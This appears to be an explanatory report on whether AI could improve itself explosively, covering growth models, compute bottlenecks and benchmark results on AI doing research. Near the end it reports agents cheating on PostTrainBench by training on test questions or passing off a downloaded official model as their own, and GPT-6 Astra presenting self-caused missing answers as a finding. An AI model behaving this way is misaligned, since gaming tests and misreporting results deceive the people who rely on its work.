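Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement it produced. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort and takes the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Its central estimates for three fields lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Two of the three intervals extend well below 1, so the data fit either of the worked examples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates, including a lower one of 0.83 for computer chess.

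The true value of r could be higher or lower than these estimates. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. Language models, for example, rely on a technique called residual connections, which owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that included academic work would show slower growth in effort and hence a higher r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues give a reason the estimates may be too high. Software and chips improved together during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to ideas may have been possible only because compute was growing.

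Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, so close to 1 that a small error in any of them could raise r above 1.

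### More researchers or better ones

The basic equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks that AI already performs. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

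Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Research needs all of the tasks, so the slower kind of improvement eventually limits how fast research advances.

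Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and both must be above 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, since AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return for capability is 3.45, based on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

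Both returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. But this finding assumes that the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite are representative of AI research, which may include many longer and vaguer tasks. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

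### Chips for experiments

If AI researchers multiply while the compute for testing their ideas stays fixed, each one can run fewer experiments. If compute accounts for two thirds of the effect of research spending, an increase in labour alone is only a third as effective as the same increase in both labour and compute. As a simple correction, Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all the others below 1 too.

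This correction assumes that labour can always partly make up for missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily a company can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can overcome any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, research output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. In that case, growth could explode only if ideas got easier to find as they accumulated, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

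Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have moved heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu looked for this shift in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using total research compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour and compute substitute well for each other. They then used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity fell to about zero. On that estimate, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because compute got cheaper while each experiment at that size got more expensive, as the models grew.

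Neither estimate is reliable. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, in a robustness check that calculated compute prices differently, although they describe their checks as giving similar results.

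Even if a ceiling exists, it might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson shows that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A year's progress would then take about 12 days, although progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. With an elasticity near zero, there would be almost no speed-up. The size of an explosion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

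### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Whether researchers need full-sized experiments depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefits of better algorithms have depended heavily on scale. Developers who kept increasing their compute gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. An important innovation may therefore look unimpressive until someone tests it with a lot of compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, similarly reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

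Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose a company has 10 units of training compute. Raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real progress works anything like this, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover much better algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

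However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The evidence on scale is still a strong reason not to assume that past gains would continue on fixed hardware, but it is weaker evidence that software alone could not bring rapid progress, because hardly anyone has tried this.

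Data might also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on course to be too scarce after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Agents doing AI research can produce some of their own data by trying a change and measuring the result, but in biology that kind of feedback often requires slow and expensive laboratory work.

### How short a cycle can get

Jones's equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. With infinitely many researchers, it gives infinite progress instantly, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much even an enormous workforce can improve it. Trammell's version is more realistic but harder to estimate, because nobody has seen research effort grow as fast as it would in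 an intelligence explosion.

Ord examines how long each cycle of improvement takes. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve their successors in steps. The generation time is the time between a system starting work on an improvement and the improved system starting work on the next. To reach infinite capability by a certain date, AI would have to complete infinitely many steps before then. Ord proves that, however large each finite step is, this is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If it does, adding the same fixed amount of capability at each step is enough, even if that amount is small.

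In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that uses the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's later argument about computing speed. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast. But shrinking doubling times do not always produce this result. If they were 2 years, then 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and so on, they would also approach zero, but their sum would grow without limit, so computers would never become infinitely fast.

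Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might revise the software around it in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole system and would probably soon run out of things to improve.

Ord therefore expects progress to go through several phases. It starts as exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually progress levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

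Growth can be extremely fast without reaching an infinite point. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, the first five would take just under four years. Computer speed would then double every month, increasing about 4,000-fold each year. Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speedup of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

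Generation time also matters for the first worked example. From the third doubling onwards, software quality doubles in less time than the three months or more that a large training run can take today. That pace requires new models that each bring several doublings at once, much shorter training runs, or improvements that need no new run. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far that can go.

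### Multiplying the links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI improving AI as a chain of links. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. When links form a loop, multiplying their elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

In an invented example, 1% better algorithms make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models add 0.8% to the pace of algorithmic improvement. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Better algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, and if a 1% improvement adds another 0.5% to the pace this way, the total is 0.9. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1, so progress in this example fades. If the second link strengthened from 0.8 to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. A shortage of chips, data or skilled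 people would weaken a link.

To apply this to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1. Combining this with an estimate of how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, they conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, made research at least 15% more productive.

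The observed productivity gain averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. If the real gain were twofold, the average would be about 4%.

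An average would also miss a recent rise in the effect of each point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the effect per point over those eight would be about twice the average and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, and their model allows for a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation also combines data on different AI models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points end at Opus 4.8. It is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for estimating how far away the threshold is.

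### Spurts and narrow accelerations

An acceleration can also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect temporary "growth spurts". First, AI may help with only some parts of the work, and the other parts then limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Second, some parts have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

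Early signs of this appear in METR's tests of agents that try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers produced improvements for longer. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that the feedback from running more AI researchers is currently weak. The result comes from one task and one generation of agents, and a better model might find improvements these agents missed.

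The acceleration might also stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, and expect it mainly in work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics. But they say it could spread, for example if a narrow system trying to do better on benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

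### Feedback through hardware and the economy

The models so far hold the supply of chips fixed, but better AI could help increase it. AI already helps with chip design, and companies that sell more capable systems can afford more hardware. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analysed several such feedback loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on the loops' combined strength, so weak loops can add up to a strong one.

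Suppose that a 1% rise in software quality increases yearly additions to software by 0.7% and yearly additions to the stock of chips by 0.4%, while a 1% rise in the stock of chips increases additions to chips by 0.7% and to software by 0.4%. If either stock is held fixed, the other's percentage growth slows over time, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates.

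According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's group found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. "Explosion" here means growth to infinity in finite time. The result gives conditions for an explosion but does not show that the real economy meets them.

These wider loops would also be slower and easier for others to interrupt, because building factories and power stations takes years. Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software-only acceleration would avoid many of these obstacles, but it would be more vulnerable to a shortage of chips for experiments.

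### What the models cannot show

Most of these models track AI labour rather than intelligence, so they can't show what the extra labour would achieve. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. A billion copies of a good researcher might lead to superintelligence, but that depends on what the copies discover, which the growth equation can't predict. The models also have no term for whether people can understand or correct the systems, so they aren't direct evidence for or against the claim about control.

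The present values of r or the elasticities also don't determine future growth. Ord shows that whether growth eventually becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement, which can't be measured over a limited period. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity in a finite time. Values near a threshold are especially unhelpful, because a small difference there separates slowing growth from accelerating growth, and the available measurements are rough.

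Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling of the existing data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves its algorithms, which would test directly whether chips limit progress. It could also check whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run, so very few organisations could run one.

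## What capability tests show about the step from narrow to general and beyond

The growth models describe what happens once AI can do a researcher's whole job. To judge whether AI is close to that, researchers give AI systems tasks and compare their results with people's. The longest record of such comparisons comes from board games.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them using rules its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Those rules were about chess, so they were no use for Go. Go has far more possible moves, and nobody had managed to write down good rules for judging its positions.

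AlphaGo got round this by learning. DeepMind trained it to imitate strong human players and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the time, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and, according to Scientific American, needed only days to overtake the versions that had beaten the best human players.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, took the same method beyond Go. It started with the rules of a game and random moves. At each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search explored where those moves might lead. The network then trained to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from. This worked for chess,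 Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with hardly any changes. By DeepMind's account, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person, after four hours of training.

Chess programs with hand-written rules took about forty years to go from weak amateur play to Deep Blue's victory. AlphaZero went from random moves to well past the best human players in an afternoon, though it used some 5,000 specialised chips. Reaching the human level did not slow its progress. This is good evidence that AI can far surpass people, and do so quickly, at a task with exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice.

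DeepMind used one method for a whole class of games, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had mastered chess could not play Go. Each system was therefore narrow, and the method's success across games is not evidence of generality. The method also needs many repeated attempts and a clear score, which most work does not offer. A lawyer, for example, cannot replay a negotiation millions of times or get an undisputed score at the end.

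### One training task, many skills

Language models became broad because their single training task, predicting the next piece of text, draws on many skills. Predicting the next word of a French translation requires some ability to translate, predicting the next line of a program requires some programming, and predicting the end of a worked sum requires some arithmetic. People have written about nearly everything they do, so training on their text rewards thousands of skills at once. The user chooses among these skills by typing a request, so the developer doesn't have to train a new network for each one.

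A model may show this breadth because it can work out problems that are new to it, or because it has seen so much text that few problems are new. An ordinary exam can't separate these explanations, because a student who understands physics may get the same mark as one who has memorised ten thousand solved problems. To tell the two students apart, the examiner has to set a kind of problem that neither has seen.

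François Chollet, the critic of the explosion argument, built a definition of intelligence on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can get high skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so Chollet thinks skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. AlphaZero does badly by this definition because it played about 44 million games in its full chess training, about a hundred times as many as a person would play at twenty games a day for sixty years.

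### Tests of learning efficiency

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

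Language models did poorly on the first version until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored highly. Chollet did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

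The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, treats this as a measure of how efficiently the player turns information into a working strategy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. In one common failure, the model correctly learned what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

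Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from roughly 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It had also made the scoring more lenient by using the median player as the standard instead of the second-best, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as marginal, so this change can't account for the jump.

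The score depended heavily on the software around the model and on its reasoning setting. The 99.9% came from a setup that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carried forward only the notes it wrote, the best score was 62.7%, and it fell to 17.5% at a low reasoning setting.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only retrieve what they have seen, since the games were unfamiliar and Astra learned them in fewer moves than most people. But they do not establish general ability, because the test counts only the actions a player takes in the game. Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system brings to it, and Astra had far more training than any person could. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize, which does not regard Astra as AGI,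 is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

### How long a task AI can finish

A different approach is to measure tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon in this way at METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do more than a hundred tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, for example, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

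chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The agent then has a 33% chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, which makes its 80% time horizon half an hour.

The horizon has grown greatly. The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's chart, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information on METR's November 2026 update.

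| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours, about the length of a working week.

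Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks and METR had few longer ones to test it on. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

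A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so an employee who knew the project well would often be faster.

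The more serious limit is the choice of tasks. They mostly involve software, come with complete instructions, and can be scored by a program. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the original tasks also involved no cooperation or competition with others and rarely punished a mistake, and that the human times came from a small and biased sample. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no use for judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a poor sample of people could not account for a rise from 30 seconds to a working week. But the criticism of the absolute values is sound. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

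The Remote Labor Index shows how large the difference can be. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Half of the projects took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Opus 4.6 completed about 4% of the projects, whereas its 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might suggest about half. Progress was fast here too, but from a much lower starting point. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 16.1%, up from 2.5% for the best agent about eight months earlier, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports.

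Even in software, AI agents have shorter time horizons outside the benchmark. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents inside OpenAI succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's drawn through those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gets a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. The 80% horizons Naam extrapolates from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long.

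Part of this gap comes from how human time is measured. OpenAI's estimates may be based on staff who know the code, while METR's times come from newcomers, who can take as much as ten times longer. The rest is probably because real work is messier than test tasks. The 80% figure is also more useful for deciding whether an agent can work unattended, since few employers would accept an employee who failed half the time.

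### Theorems and office work

By late 2026, AI's best and worst results were far apart. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer checked every step. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that other proofs followed, some from Google. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped to solve long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In parts of mathematics, AI has helped to reach results that the best mathematicians had failed to reach for generations.

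In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, published a test of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an earlier round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against lists of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models met 65% of the requirements, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly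 defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The code worked, and an automatic check might have passed it. But GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted the result, and catching that took someone who wondered whether the result made sense.

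The test is biased toward tasks that AI cannot do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing at the tasks that remain. Such a test is a good way to find out what models still cannot do, but models that fail every task on it may still be able to do some of Epoch's work.

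The two kinds of result also measure different things. One correct proof is enough, however many attempts failed first, whereas an employee has to do acceptable work nearly every time. A system could therefore be the best in the world at finding rare successes and still be too unreliable for a routine job.

### Why checking matters

The ease of checking an answer explains much of the gap. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof and identifying it. Without a checker, someone would have to read through thousands of wrong proofs to look for a correct one.

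Being able to check results also helps in training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful.

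The Remote Labor Index tested an AI judge on work that software cannot check, and the judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, the judge had to open the model in professional software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that is hardest for current agents.

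Ease of checking only partly explains which tasks AI does well. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Engineers can test such code, so we would expect a higher success rate if ease of checking were all that mattered. Success probably also depends on how much background knowledge a task needs and how many other systems it involves. AI has also improved at freelance projects and chart-making, even though no program can score that work perfectly.

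### Superhuman before general

Chess programs surpassed people in the 1990s, but nobody thought they were close to running a business. Today, a single model can write a proof, a legal summary and a computer game, so its weaknesses are gaps in a very broad set of abilities. Because of such gaps, a model that helps to prove famous theorems could still rank below a competent office worker on the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed.

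How long this could last depends on whether the weaker abilities are improving as fast as the stronger ones. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though from different starting points, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the time horizon in one field is a thousandth of that in software, a gap of about ten doublings. That field will reach software's present level in three years if its horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, or in ten years if each doubling takes a year. Naam argues that progress on real tasks at OpenAI has been much slower than the benchmarks suggest, which points to a longer wait, but the sudden jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a gap can also close within months.

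The stronger abilities will probably keep improving in the meantime. By the time AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, it may be far better than the best people at mathematics, programming and other fields where answers are easy to check. In that case, the step from general to superhuman ability, which Chalmers places after the arrival of human-level AI, would already be partly complete by then. The step could also begin earlier if the stronger abilities are enough to speed up AI research. That research involves some work that a program can check, such as making a training method faster, and some that it can't, such as choosing which question a laboratory should spend the next year on.

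## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

AI research involves writing code, running experiments and adjusting a method until it performs. It also takes judgement to choose a question, decide which ideas deserve scarce compute, and tell a real finding from an accidental one. A system could be excellent at carrying out research and still have poor judgement. Controlled studies can test the two abilities separately, because the experimenters set the task and choose whom to compare the AI with.

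### Improving a known score

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early comparison of AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a piece of chip-level code run faster. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are now two years old. The tasks also had clear goals and automatic scores, so RE-Bench could not test whether an agent can choose what to work on.

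AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that can be scored automatically. People supply a program and a way to score it, Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the software tests each version and builds on the best ones. Google used it to speed up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. This is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, since people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The saving is also small, and it would take about 69 like it to halve the training time. The 23% is relative to Google's existing code, so it doesn't show how AlphaEvolve compares with a team of engineers given the same time and budget.

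*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger piece of the work, post-training, which turns a model trained only to predict text into a useful assistant. In each run, the agent received one of four small models that had not been post-trained, a benchmark to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one chip. It got no code, data or recipe. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, against 7.5% for the models before post-training and 51.1% for the official assistants that professional teams had made from them. Its results varied greatly between benchmarks.

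| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling other programs correctly | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |

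The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so about two thirds of the agent's average gain required no training. But agents sometimes beat the professionals on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling other programs, while Google's own version scores 67%. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because the official teams used thousands of chip-hours but had to make a model good at everything, whereas the agent only had to raise one score.

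In one recorded run, an agent recovered well from a bad plan. Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours, but the agent had only ten. The training job timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished in time, fixed an unrelated software error and raised the trained model's programming score from zero to 37%. An experienced engineer would probably have checked the estimated finishing time in the first few minutes.

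Agents have improved quickly at this test. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the four models from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for that model's official version. This is 79% of the official improvement. Opus 4.6 achieved 36%, but that figure is based on the average score across all four models, so the comparison is rough. Scores also depend on the software around the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% with OpenAI's own tools but 7.7% with an open-source alternative. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several newer systems that raised scores by organising how agents search for data, plan and keep records.

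Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading the official model and submitting it as their own work. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to check for both, and replaced the score of any run it caught with the untrained model's score.

### Agents against alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic tried agents on an open research problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

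gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents invented methods, including some in directions the authors had expected to fail. But they had far more working hours than the two people, who were tuning existing methods, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which lets a method win partly by luck.

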